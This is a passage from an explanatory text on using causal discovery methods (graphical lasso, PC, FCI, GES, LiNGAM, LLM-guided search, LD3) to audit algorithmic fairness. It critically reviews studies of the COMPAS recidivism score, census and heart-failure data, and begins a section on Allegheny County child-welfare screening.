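The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the data, assuming a normal distribution. The last term is a penalty, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries multiplied by a number ρ that the analyst picks. With ρ at zero, the result is the ordinary precision matrix, in which no entry is exactly zero. As ρ grows, each entry has to improve the fit by more to stay nonzero. Entries that don't become exactly zero, and their lines disappear from the graph. Luo drew graphs with ρ at 0.001, in small steps from 0.05 to 0.325, and at 1,000, and noted when the line between gender and height disappeared. The higher ρ was at that point, the stronger Luo took the direct relationship to be.

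All three methods flagged the biased data. The Input Accountability Test and the multiple regression also flagged height in the unbiased data, each with a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The graphical lasso dropped the line in the unbiased data from the third graph onwards, at a penalty of 0.075, while in the biased data the line lasted until the second-to-last graph. Luo concluded that the lasso worked best, but that it depends heavily on ρ and there is no rule yet for choosing ρ.

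The Input Accountability Test failed because it left out the background variables. The regression's failure is harder to explain, because it included every variable in the formula for height. Luo attributes it to p-values shrinking as samples grow, but they shrink this way only when there is an effect to detect. If a coefficient is truly zero and the regression has the right form, its p-value falls below 0.05 one time in twenty, whether there are 800 records or 450,000. With 800 records, a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ requires a partial correlation between gender and height of at least about 0.28, which is too large to be chance or a trivial effect magnified by a large sample. Something in the simulated data still linked gender to height after the linear adjustment, perhaps because the formula was nonlinear.

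The lasso shrank a sizeable partial correlation to zero. That result happened to match how Luo had built the data, but it would not have matched at penalties of 0.001 and 0.05. Only someone who already knew the answer could have known that a penalty of 0.075 was large enough.

The order in which lines disappear as the penalty rises is not a reliable guide either. The penalty acts on the precision matrix, and whether a line stays depends on how much it improves the fit to the covariances, which is not the same as the size of its partial correlation. Two of the populations from earlier in this section show the difference. In the model with equalised averages, race has a real effect on the score and a partial correlation of −0.25, but the lasso drops the line at a penalty of about 0.11. The false line from measurement error, in a model that does not use race, has a partial correlation of only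 0.09 but survives until about 0.20. An auditor who set the penalty between these two values and trusted the remaining lines would wrongly conclude that only the second model uses race.

Luo acknowledges other limits. The lasso assumes normally distributed variables, which gender and race are not. Real data would lack some variables that the simulation included. A method that examines gender and race separately would also miss discrimination by an employer who hires Black men and White women but no Black women, because there may be no gap by gender or race alone.

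## Census and heart-failure data: rival algorithms, rival graphs

The arrows in a simulation are known in advance, but with real records someone has to supply them or try to learn them from the data with causal discovery software. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran several such programs on the same criminal records, and the resulting graphs differed on whether race had any direct effect on reoffending. Following one program through its steps makes the reasons easier to see.

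### How the PC algorithm finds arrows

Suppose race and chronic illness both affect poverty, poverty raises a model's score, and nothing else connects these four variables. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair, which gives six lines. It then tests each pair with nothing held fixed. Race and illness are unrelated, so PC deletes the line between them. Next it tests the remaining pairs with one neighbouring variable held fixed. Race and the score are independent given poverty, and so are illness and the score. Deleting those two lines leaves three, which all end at poverty. With more variables, PC would go on to fix two at a time, then three, until no variable had enough neighbours left to test. Each time it deletes a line, it stores the set of variables it held fixed.

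PC uses the stored sets to direct the lines. Race and illness are both joined to poverty but not to each other, and they were independent when poverty was not fixed. This happens only if poverty is a collider, so PC draws race → poverty ← illness. It then uses these arrows to direct other lines. An arrow from the score to poverty would make poverty a collider between race and the score, but those two became independent when poverty was fixed, which rules out a collider. The last line must therefore be poverty → score. PC also directs a line when the opposite direction would create a loop.

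Without illness in the data, PC orients no edges and returns race – poverty – score, which could be a chain or a fork.

PC removes the line between two variables if at least one set of controls makes them independent, so it avoids the false lines that a conditional-independence graph draws when it controls for a shared effect, such as enrolment in the hospital program. But trying more sets of controls also makes it more likely that cancelling effects will remove a real line, as with the model trained to equalise group averages.

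### Hidden causes and bidirected edges

PC assumes that the dataset includes every common cause of its variables. This assumption fails in the simulated population with the hidden illness, and PC again draws race → poverty ← score, which wrongly implies that the score causes poverty.

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden causes. It starts from the same deletions, then puts a circle, meaning "unknown", at both ends of every remaining line, as the appendix to *Causal Discovery for Fairness* describes. The tests can replace a circle with an arrowhead or a plain tail. An arrowhead at poverty means that poverty does not cause the variable at the other end. In the hidden-illness example, FCI returns race o→ poverty ←o score. The link between poverty and score means that either the score causes poverty or something unrecorded causes both. The auditor knows that poverty came before the score,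 which leaves only the hidden cause.

With more variables, FCI can sometimes detect a hidden common cause from the data alone. Suppose the file also records age, which in this invented population raises the score and is unrelated to everything else. Age and poverty are both joined to the score, and they are independent but become dependent once the score is fixed. FCI therefore adds an arrowhead at the score to the line between poverty and the score, which already has one at poverty. The line is now a bidirected edge, poverty ↔ score, which means that neither causes the other and a hidden variable affects both. PC cannot draw such an edge. A bidirected edge between race and a model's output would be a good reason not to call their link an effect of race, though it rests on the same fallible tests as the rest of the graph.

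Other programs score whole graphs. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no lines, repeatedly adds the line that improves the score most, and later removes lines as long as doing so improves the score. The score is the fit to the data minus a penalty for each extra parameter, and this penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of records. LiNGAM instead assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is not bell-shaped, and it uses the noise to direct every arrow.

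Binkytė and colleagues tried all four algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a graph with seven arrows. With Gaussian noise, PC, FCI and GES directed four arrows correctly and left three lines undirected, and more data would not have settled those three. LiNGAM directed every line but got the graph wrong. With uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered the whole graph. Both of LiNGAM's graphs have an arrowhead on every line, so a reader can't tell from the output which one is wrong.

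### Race and reoffending, sex and income

For a real case, Binkytė and colleagues used the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They kept five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the person committed a violent crime within two years. The only background knowledge they gave the programs was a time order, with race, sex and age first, then prior offences, then reoffending. PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending. GES did not, and neither did a method for finding discrimination in databases from Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues' *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015).

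The estimated effect of race also depended on the graph. The unadjusted gap between non-white and white defendants was 12.5 percentage points. All of it counted as an effect of race if the arrows ran from race to age and from race to sex, but only 5.0 points did in a version of FCI's graph where age and sex were confounders.

Binkytė and colleagues also separated "indirect discrimination", meaning effects through variables they considered illegitimate grounds (here age and sex), from "explained" effects through prior offences. PC had left the lines linking race to age and sex undirected, so they tried every combination of directions that the data allowed. With both arrows pointing away from race, indirect discrimination was 9.6 points against non-white defendants. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed the result to 6.4 points in their favour.

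This result is alarming, but it owes a lot to arrows that nobody would defend. Neither a person's age nor their race causes the other. If the two are correlated among defendants, it is likely because of who gets arrested and how the age profiles of racial groups differ. The tiers allowed these arrows because race, sex and age shared a tier. An auditor who ruled out both directions would compare defendants of the same age and sex, and the only total effect reported on that basis is FCI's 5.0 points. The disagreement over the direct arrow is more serious, because no common-sense rule settles it. Binkytė and colleagues attribute it partly to the threshold each program uses to accept a link as real.

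Results for sex and income were similar in the Adult dataset, which is drawn from US census records and shows whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. With GES, the total effect of being a woman was a disadvantage of 15.7 or 19.6 points, depending on the arrow between age and sex. With PC and FCI, which produced the same graph, indirect discrimination ranged from 0.3 points in women's favour, with an arrow from age to sex, to 18.4 points against them, with an arrow from sex to age. Effects explained by education were positive under PC and FCI and zero or slightly negative under GES. Only Bonchi's method drew a direct arrow from sex to income.

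### A weaker definition of cause

Bonchi and colleagues took their definition of a candidate cause from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. One event is a candidate cause of another if it comes first and the second event is more common when the first is present. Each value of a variable, such as "Black" or "female", gets its own dot. The analyst supplies the time order, and the program draws every arrow that meets the definition, then prunes the result using a penalised score like that of GES. An arrow's weight is how much more probable the effect is when the cause is present, P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

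To measure discrimination, Bonchi and colleagues started random walks at a group's node, chose each step in proportion to the edge weights, and counted the share of walks that reached the bad outcome before the good one. In the full Adult data of 48,842 people, the score for "Black" was 0.994. Yet 87.9% of Black people in the data had low incomes, compared with 74.8% of everyone else, so a gap of 13 percentage points produced a score of nearly 1. The score for men was 0, even though most men in the data earned $50,000 or less. Bonchi and colleagues present such clear-cut scores as a strength, but the scores show only the direction of the gap and are useless for measuring its size.

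Their best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where departments rejected 69.6% of the women and 56.3% of the men in the data. The learned graph has no arrow from "female" to rejection, and every route between the two passes through four departments with low admission rates. Bonchi and colleagues conclude that the choice of department explains the whole gap.

Their own table does not quite support that. Department A admitted 89 of 108 women (82%) and 512 of 825 men (62%), a difference far too large to be chance, so sex and admission are dependent even with department held fixed. The graph could not have shown an arrow from "female" to admission, because the method's first step requires admission to be more common among women overall, and it was less common. A model trained to give both groups the same average decision would pass for the same reason. The method tests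 the raw gap before adjusting for anything, so it cannot find an effect that appears only after adjustment.

### An audit of heart-failure records

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 299 heart-failure patients to compare learned graphs with one drawn by a specialist. The protected attribute was gender and the outcome was death. The other variables included age, smoking, diabetes, anaemia, blood pressure, several blood tests, and ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

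A domain expert helped the researchers draw the reference graph, which they supported with medical literature. In it smoking raises blood pressure, high blood pressure leads to heart failure and a lower ejection fraction, and diabetes damages the kidneys, which disturbs the level of salt in the blood. The graph joins 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. Nagesh and colleagues then ran PC, FCI, GES and a version of LiNGAM on the records and compared the lines, ignoring direction:

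| Algorithm | Expert's 27 links found | Extra links | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 | 24 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 | 24 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 | 20 |

These results are poor, since a program that returned no links would have made 27 errors. The small sample explains much of this. With 299 patients, a test at the 5% level can detect a link only if the partial correlation is about 0.11 or more, and the usual GES penalty in a linear model requires about 0.14, so GES drew the fewest links and the fewest extra ones.

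Nagesh and colleagues compared the effects of gender only under the expert's graph and FCI's, so the audit does not show which paths from gender to death PC, GES and LiNGAM would have kept. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.88% under the expert's graph and +3.17% under FCI's, while the indirect effect went from −4.48% to +5.03%. These sign changes should not be taken as a finding about gender, because the standard deviations of both estimates exceeded 39% under the expert's graph, and neither graph's direct effect was distinguishable from zero. The FCI estimates had standard deviations below 10%, but a graph that has lost most of its links can give less variable estimates that are no more accurate.

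The change in the routes is more informative. Ejection fraction was the only variable that carried an effect of gender in both graphs, and its contribution fell from 3.59% to 2.41%. Under FCI, every other variable went from being a mediator to being a source of "spurious" association between gender and death. Diabetes or smoking could be such a source only if it caused a patient's gender, which is impossible, or shared a cause with it. A shared cause could arise through the way patients reach the hospital, but an auditor would want evidence for it.

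The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on one expert, was drawn after the data were collected, and contains loops, which none of the four programs can return as a valid answer. It also treats poor follow-up as a cause of death, but the follow-up variable measures how long the hospital monitored the patient, and monitoring ends when the patient dies. A short follow-up is therefore partly a result of death, and holding it fixed can create false links among the causes of death. The audit shows how much two graphs can disagree about the same patients, but it doesn't show which graph is closer to the truth.

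### Asking a language model for the arrows

Because 299 records are too few to settle 78 possible links, some researchers have turned to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about causes and effects. The simplest method is to ask a model about every pair of variables. Breadth-first search needs fewer queries. It starts by asking the model which variables have no causes in the dataset, then asks which variables each of those causes, and repeats the second question for each newly found variable.

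Zanna and Sano (2026), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, combined breadth-first search with statistics. Their program gives each pair of variables a priority:

S(x, y) = w₁ · (MI + PC)/2 + w₂ · confidence + w₃ · 1.5/(1 + times asked)

Here MI is mutual information, which measures dependence of any shape, and PC is the partial correlation. Confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its earlier answer. The program takes the pair with the highest priority and asks GPT-4 whether x causes y. If GPT-4 answers yes and an arrow from x to y would not create a loop, the program adds the arrow to the graph.

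The test used artificial data modelled on the Adult records, with 15 variables and 28 arrows in the true graph. These included direct arrows from race and sex to income, added to represent bias. The graph also had 25 indirect paths from race, sex and age. The combined method drew only 17 arrows on average, 79% of them correct, and found 46% of the true arrows. Asking about every pair of variables found 81% of the true arrows but produced 69 in total, most of them false.

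The extended version of *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) reports that PC and GES missed both direct arrows in the planted bias. Two programs that fit the whole graph by numerical optimisation found no true path of any kind from race, sex or age to income. The two simpler language-model methods found both arrows but added a false one from age to income, which the paper attributes to the model's priors about demographic variables. Only the combined method found both arrows without adding the false one. GES missed both arrows but still got an overall bias score fairly close to the true one because it drew so many false paths, so a summary score can look right even when the graph is wrong.

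This test favors the combined method in two ways. First, Zanna and Sano reported the best settings from a search. An earlier version, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025), describes such a search for a medical benchmark, with 1,000 trials judged by how well each graph matched the true one. An auditor couldn't tune the settings this way without a true graph. Second, the planted arrows are the ones a language model would guess. Discussions of American incomes often mention race and sex, so a model that always answered "yes" for those two would have found both arrows without any data. A fairer test would include populations in which race has no direct effect and measure how often the model still draws that arrow.

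*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* reports the opposite error. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for three complete graphs at a time, had it merge the best two, and then told it to improve the result by removing weakly justified arrows. One benchmark was an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, with a reference effect of −0.572.

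Over five runs, the new method produced more accurate graphs on average than asking about pairs or searching breadth-first, but it got the effect of sex wrong every time. In four runs the final graph had no arrows leaving sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The model had proposed such arrows at first, but the merge removed them all in one of these runs and the improvement step deleted them all in the other three. Across all three language-model methods, 12 of 15 runs reached the wrong verdict. Asking about pairs produced a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four of five runs, and one of those four gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

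GES was the only conventional program to reach the right conclusion, and it did so by luck. Its graph had nine paths from sex to the test score, and the absolute values of their effects added up to about seven times the size of the true effect. Only one of the nine paths was real, and its effect had the wrong sign. The nine effects happened to partly cancel, leaving a negative total.

Language models relax the faithfulness assumption in that they can propose an arrow between two variables that look independent in the data. But in Zanna and Sano's program, a pair whose effects cancel has low mutual information and partial correlation, so the program puts it late in the queue and the search may stop before reaching it. The number of questions allowed affected accuracy more than any other setting.

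The auditor has to assume, instead of faithfulness, that what people have written about race, sex and income is true of the population in the dataset. Zanna and Sano accept that language models may repeat stereotypes and argue that the statistical weighting guards against this. The protection is weak because the statistics only determine which question is asked, and the language model alone answers it. The models' priors are also inconsistent, since one model added a demographic arrow that did not exist and another deleted one that did. Both studies used models from 2024. Newer ones are probably more accurate about medicine and economics, but they still could not determine whether a particular company's risk score uses race, which is what an audit is meant to establish.

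### What would make a learned graph credible

The easiest improvement is to add a time order, which provides information that no independence test can supply. It can also determine the direction of arrows beyond the one it applies to. In the simulated graph of Binkytė and colleagues, knowing that one variable came before its neighbour would have determined the direction of a second arrow further along, through the propagation step that PC uses.

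Tiers alone allow too many edges, so the auditor should also list forbidden ones. For most audits, the list would ban any arrow into race, any arrow from the model's score to something measured earlier, and any arrow between race and age in either direction. If race and age are still correlated, the program must be able to draw a bidirected edge between them, which favours FCI over PC. If the COMPAS analysis had used this list, the reversal from 9.6 points against non-white defendants to 6.4 points in their favour could not have arisen.

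Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, suggest running a program such as PC first and then asking experts to add or remove edges and to decide which mediators are acceptable reasons for a gap. People do need to decide which reasons are acceptable, since no dataset contains that judgement. But it is safer to write down the forbidden edges before anyone sees the graph, because experts who edit a finished graph may remove edges they find unwelcome, and readers could not tell.

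Resampling shows how much of the graph depends on the particular people in the file. The auditor repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the records, allowing duplicates, reruns the whole discovery on each sample, and reports how often each link appears. Re-estimating only the effects in a fixed graph is not enough, because any link missing from that graph stays missing. Nagesh and colleagues re-estimated effects this way in 1,000 resamples of the Alzheimer's data, and a graph with no route from sex to the test score gives an effect of exactly zero in all of them. Rerunning discovery would reveal an unstable link, but not an error that recurs across samples. With 10,000 records, the false link caused by a poor measure of poverty would appear in almost every sample.

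Finally, the auditor should report every graph that fits the data and the stated restrictions, and the range of effects those graphs imply. Binkytė and colleagues did this within each program's output, and the ranges were more informative than any single estimate. Comparing programs widens the range further, because each has its own threshold for keeping a link. If race has a direct arrow in all of these graphs, the finding at least does not depend on the choice of software. In the COMPAS data, race had a direct arrow in two of the four graphs.

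## The COMPAS recidivism score: an edge that remains

The Broward County graphs in the previous section were about reoffending, but an audit of a model is about its output, which here is a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). This commercial software from Northpointe rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and the dispute that followed shaped much of the later research on fair algorithms. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes part of the evidence, a regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted whether each person had a medium or high score (5 or above) from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and any new arrest within two years. With the other variables held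 fixed, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score.

The regression's coefficients show that this figure describes men aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and were not arrested again. Among them, a white man had an 18% chance of a medium or high score and a Black man had a 26% chance. For otherwise similar men with five prior offences, the chances were 45% and 57%, so the relative difference was only about a quarter.

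Later arrests should not have been one of the controls. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that nobody could have known about them when the software produced the score. Controlling for something that comes after the score can create an edge by itself, as enrolment did in the hospital example.

### Searching only for the causes of the score

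The PC algorithm tries to draw the whole graph, most of which an auditor doesn't need. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, introduced a program called LD3 that looks only for the direct causes of one outcome and then checks whether race is among them. It starts with race, the outcome and a list of other variables, and works as follows:

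1. Test each variable against race and against the outcome. Discard it if it is unrelated to both, or if its link to the outcome disappears once race is fixed.
2. Set aside any variable that is unrelated to race at first but becomes related to it once the outcome is fixed. This pattern means that the outcome is a collider, so the variable must be a cause of the outcome that has nothing to do with race.
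3. Test each remaining variable against the outcome, with race and all the other undiscarded variables fixed. Any that still depend on the outcome count as direct causes. Then run a similar test on the variables set aside in step 2.
4. Test race against the outcome with the direct causes that are related to race held fixed. If the two are still dependent, report a direct edge.

Each variable needs at most five tests, so a search with seven variables takes at most 36. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of variables, whereas in PC it can grow exponentially.

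Like PC, LD3 assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness. It also assumes that the outcome does not affect any other variable in the file, which is why Maasch and colleagues removed reoffending from the data when they studied the score. Finally, it assumes that the file includes every direct cause of the outcome. If one is missing, race can stay linked to the outcome through it, and step 4 then produces a direct edge that does not exist.

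Maasch and colleagues tested the last assumption on a simulated graph of 18 variables in which the true direct effect was 1.25. Hiding variables that did not directly affect the outcome left the estimate at 1.25, but hiding either of two confounders that did raised it to about 1.7. The direct edge was real in this simulation, so the test could not show how often a hidden cause produces a false edge.

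Under these assumptions, an ordinary conditional-independence graph would lead to the same conclusion about race, but less precisely. In one simulation with curved relationships, the variance of the estimate was at least 12.6 times as large when controlling for all the other variables as when controlling for LD3's shorter list. Missing variables can make LD3's result wrong just as easily as the graph's.

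### The same controls, two outcomes

The COMPAS analysis covered 6,150 defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. The other variables were sex, age, prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and three counts of juvenile offences. Maasch and colleagues ran LD3, PC and LDECC, another local search program, at significance levels of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. They then estimated the adjusted gap, the average difference between Black and white defendants who match on the direct causes each program found.

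All three programs kept the edge from race to the risk score at every significance level, and the adjusted gap was always significant. They disagreed about actual reoffending within two years. LD3 never found a significant adjusted gap (the p-values were 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77), while PC and LDECC swung between strong significance and none. Arranging the estimates by what the programs held fixed shows why:

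| Variables held fixed | Gap in risk score (scale of 1 to 10) | Gap in reoffending (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 12 |
| Charge | 1.56 | – |
| Prior offences | – | 5.8 to 5.9 |
| Age and sex | – | 8.2 |
| Age and prior offences | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Age, prior offences and sex | – | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| The causes LD3 found | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The reoffending gap nearly disappears whenever both age and prior offences are held fixed. PC missed age at the two stricter levels and LDECC missed prior offences at 5%, and those are the runs in which the estimated effect of race was significant. An auditor who saw only one run could have reported either a significant effect of race or no significant effect, depending on the run.

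LD3's result for reoffending is less clear-cut than it appears from its p-values, because at the 1% and 5% significance levels LD3 still drew an edge from race to reoffending, although the estimated effect was under one percentage point. It used a chi-squared test, which sorts people into a group for each combination of control values and becomes unreliable when many groups are tiny. Race may also have opposite effects in different groups, and these could cancel in the average, which is why Maasch and colleagues advise caution in interpreting an estimated effect of zero.

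The contrast between the two columns matters more than the edge itself. Among people of similar age and record, Black defendants scored about 0.7 points higher, yet the police arrested them again at about the same rate. The part of the score gap that remains after adjustment therefore seems not to help predict new arrests. This evidence is only suggestive, because the intervals around LD3's estimates allow a reoffending gap of up to 3.7 percentage points.

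This result can hold alongside another of ProPublica's findings, which may seem to conflict with it. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so at a given score level the software did not overstate the risk of Black defendants. Both results can hold because the score is only a rough guide to age and criminal record, so Black defendants tend to have longer records than white defendants with the same score. In the same way, among people with the same recorded poverty, members of the poorer group tend to be actually poorer.

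Maasch and colleagues also applied LD3 to adults on the US liver transplant waiting list, 21,101 from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022. An edge from sex to receiving a liver remained in both periods, with an adjusted gap of 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, though they call these results preliminary.

### Age in three bands

An edge can remain because the adjustment used the wrong curve for a variable such as age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age. If the Black defendants within a band are younger on average, the age differences that the band misses can look like an effect of race, as with the income bands in the simulations.

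Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in the published version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that this is what went wrong. Their 2018 version wrongly described ProPublica's mistake as assuming a straight-line relationship with age. Race and age are linked in Broward County, where the median age at assessment was 27 for Black people and 33 for white people. *Conditional Independence Tests*, a worked example in R, rejects independence between race and age in the COMPAS data with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. It also notes that the file lacks the variables that might explain the link.

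Rudin and colleagues studied how the score depends on age with a method that works even when most of the inputs are missing. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violent-crime score as a weighted sum. A higher age and a higher age at first arrest lower it, while a history of violence, a history of violating probation or parole, and problems with work and schooling raise it. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has zero on everything else. The missing inputs can only raise scores above that minimum, so the lower boundary of a plot of everyone's scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

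In the data, the boundary was a curve, not the straight line it would be if the guide's formula were exact. The general score, before conversion to the ten-point scale, fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent-crime score fell by 0.205 a year up to about 22 and by only 0.026 a year after 48.

The method requires that, at nearly every age, at least one person in the data scores zero on the questions Rudin and colleagues could not see. They could not check this directly, but they found that several people of the same age often had exactly the same lowest score, which would be an unlikely coincidence if unseen answers were adding to it. To test whether the curve arose because the data contained more young people, and so more extreme scores at young ages, they sampled at most 150 people of each age and got almost the same curve.

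Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker take this as a sign that the software does transform age.

The curve shows how much variation in score the age bands can miss. Defendants aged 27 and 33 are in the same band, but the curve puts them 0.34 points apart on the unconverted general score. On the violent-crime score, an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old are 0.92 points apart, though both are in the "under 25" band. LD3 probably has the same problem. Its test assumes nothing about the shape of a relationship, but Maasch and colleagues list the banded age column.

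There is some evidence that the bands are not the whole explanation. Younger people reoffend more often, so bands that miss part of the age difference should leave a gap in reoffending as well as in the score, and LD3 found almost none. A more direct test is to handle age properly and see whether the edge disappears. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each general score and then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. The table gives the typical size of the prediction errors, and the last column calculates how much of the remaining variance race accounts for:

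| Method | Error without race | Error with race | Share of remaining variance due to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 3.8% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 3.3% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 5.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 3.8% |

For every model that included race, Rudin and colleagues found one without it that was almost as accurate. They therefore argue that race need not be an important factor in the COMPAS score, and conclude that the score has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are fixed.

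"Weak" is a fair description, but an auditor would still include this edge in a graph. A share of 3.8% corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.19, which is detectable with roughly 100 records. If race consisted of two equal groups, the gap between them would be at least 0.22 points on the unconverted score, about the same as the effect of a four-year age difference for defendants under 33. These conversions are approximate because the data had more than two racial categories. Even a small change in prediction error can correspond to a difference between groups that most people would care about.

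The two studies' findings are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Fitting the wrong curve for age can inflate the edge between race and the score, and we can't tell from ProPublica's regression by how much. But an edge remains even when age is modeled much better, so something else must account for it.

### What a direct edge means if race is not an input

Race does not appear in Northpointe's description of the score. The general score combines age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which cover criminal involvement, substance abuse, and work and education. Rudin and colleagues reproduce the questions behind the subscales, and none of those listed is about race. If Northpointe's description is complete, two people with the same inputs get the same score whatever their race, because the software adds no random noise. Race would then have no direct effect on the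 score, and an auditor with all the inputs would find no edge between race and the score.

The description may be incomplete, since it seems to have been wrong, or at least imprecise, about age. Still, an auditor can explain the edge without supposing that the software secretly uses race, because the public data omit most of the inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire has up to 137 items, 26 of which count toward the general score. From public records, Rudin and colleagues could work out all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. Baer and colleagues note that ProPublica had neither the exact inputs nor the formula.

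Many of the missing questions are about job prospects and money. They ask whether the person has a job, how much of the past year they spent working or studying, whether they have a trade, and whether they finished high school. One asks how hard it is for them to find work above the minimum wage compared with other people. Rudin and colleagues consider such questions direct proxies for socioeconomic status. If Black defendants in Broward County had more trouble finding work, their answers could raise their scores, and a graph without those answers would show an edge from race to the score. An auditor might then conclude that the gap is about race because it remains after adjustment for other factors, when it actually arises through poverty.

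The missing questions could remove the edge without being closely related to race. Since the score comes from a formula, its inputs together account for all of its variation. If the missing inputs account for all the variation in the score that age and criminal history leave unexplained in the linear model above, they would remove the edge by explaining 3.8% of the remaining variance in race. If they account for only half of that unexplained variation, they would have to explain about 7%. Figures like these are quite plausible for questions about unemployment and schooling, but checking them would require the answers to those questions.

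Errors in the recorded inputs could also produce the edge. Northpointe says that the software counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the score's dependence on criminal history became somewhat clearer. They also found defendants whose scores made little sense, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violent-crime score. Missing answers cannot explain that score, because under the documented formula they could only have raised it. Most likely, somebody entered the criminal record incorrectly or left it out. Holding the public record fixed therefore does not always hold the software's actual inputs fixed.

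At all three significance levels, LD3 also labeled the seriousness of the current charge a direct cause of the general score, although according to Rudin and colleagues the score does not take the current charge into account. At the 5% level, LD3 added an edge from sex, which is not in the documented formula either. These edges show an auditor how LD3 treats variables that the software apparently does not use. LD3 presumably connected the charge to the score because the charge is related to something missing or badly measured. The edge from race could have arisen in the same way.

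Maasch and colleagues cite the documentation in support of their program, LD3. Northpointe's guide lists juvenile delinquency among the factors in the score, and LD3 found an edge from juvenile offences every time, while PC and LDECC never did. This shows that LD3 is good at detecting real inputs. But the edge from the charge suggests that it is less good at rejecting variables that are not inputs, which is the ability that matters for an accusation of direct discrimination.

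They describe the result more carefully than the term "direct discrimination" suggests, saying that recorded confounders and mediators do not fully explain the effect of race on the score. In a footnote, they add that if the file lacks a direct cause of the score, some of the effect might come from unobserved variables, and that ProPublica's data alone cannot settle this. Elsewhere they warn that their method can report direct discrimination where there is none if nobody has measured any variable along some path from race to the outcome. Because 22 documented inputs are missing, we should treat the COMPAS result as a case of this kind and call the edge direct only relative to the seven variables in the file.

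### What the full inputs would settle

Agencies that use COMPAS already have the missing information. Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that every one of them has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. Defendants lack this access, and in Wisconsin, where one challenged the use of COMPAS in court, the reports that judges receive before sentencing carry a notice that the company treats the weighting of factors as proprietary. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent, and they welcomed this as a big change.

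An agency with the inputs and the formula could recompute every score. If the formula reproduced them all without race as an input, the software would not use race, and no independence test would be needed. Any mismatches would point to mistakes in the inputs, which also matter to the people scored.

The agency could also say exactly where the gap comes from. Rudin and colleagues believe that the formula adds up separate contributions from age, criminal history and the other subscales. If so, the gap between two groups' average unconverted scores is the sum of the gaps in those contributions, and the agency could report how many points come from age, how many from past arrests and how many from the questions on work and schooling. This calculation would be far more reliable than any graph learned from seven columns of public data.

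The arithmetic would not explain why the groups differ in those inputs. Past arrests, for instance, depend partly on where the police patrol, so a gap that arises through criminal history can still reflect how the police treat Black people. The arithmetic also would not show whether a court should hold unemployment against a defendant.

However, an agency with the full inputs could run a test that bears on that decision. It could drop the questions on work and schooling, refit the score and see whether its predictions got worse. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones did. If the predictions did not get worse, the dropped questions would have been widening the racial gap without improving accuracy, whether or not we call their effect direct.

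## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: race and poverty

Auditors of the COMPAS score worked from public records that lacked most of its inputs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has been more open about the score it uses for reports of child neglect. Outside researchers have obtained the inputs, the weights and several years of decisions, so they can check claims about race and poverty for which ProPublica's data was insufficient.

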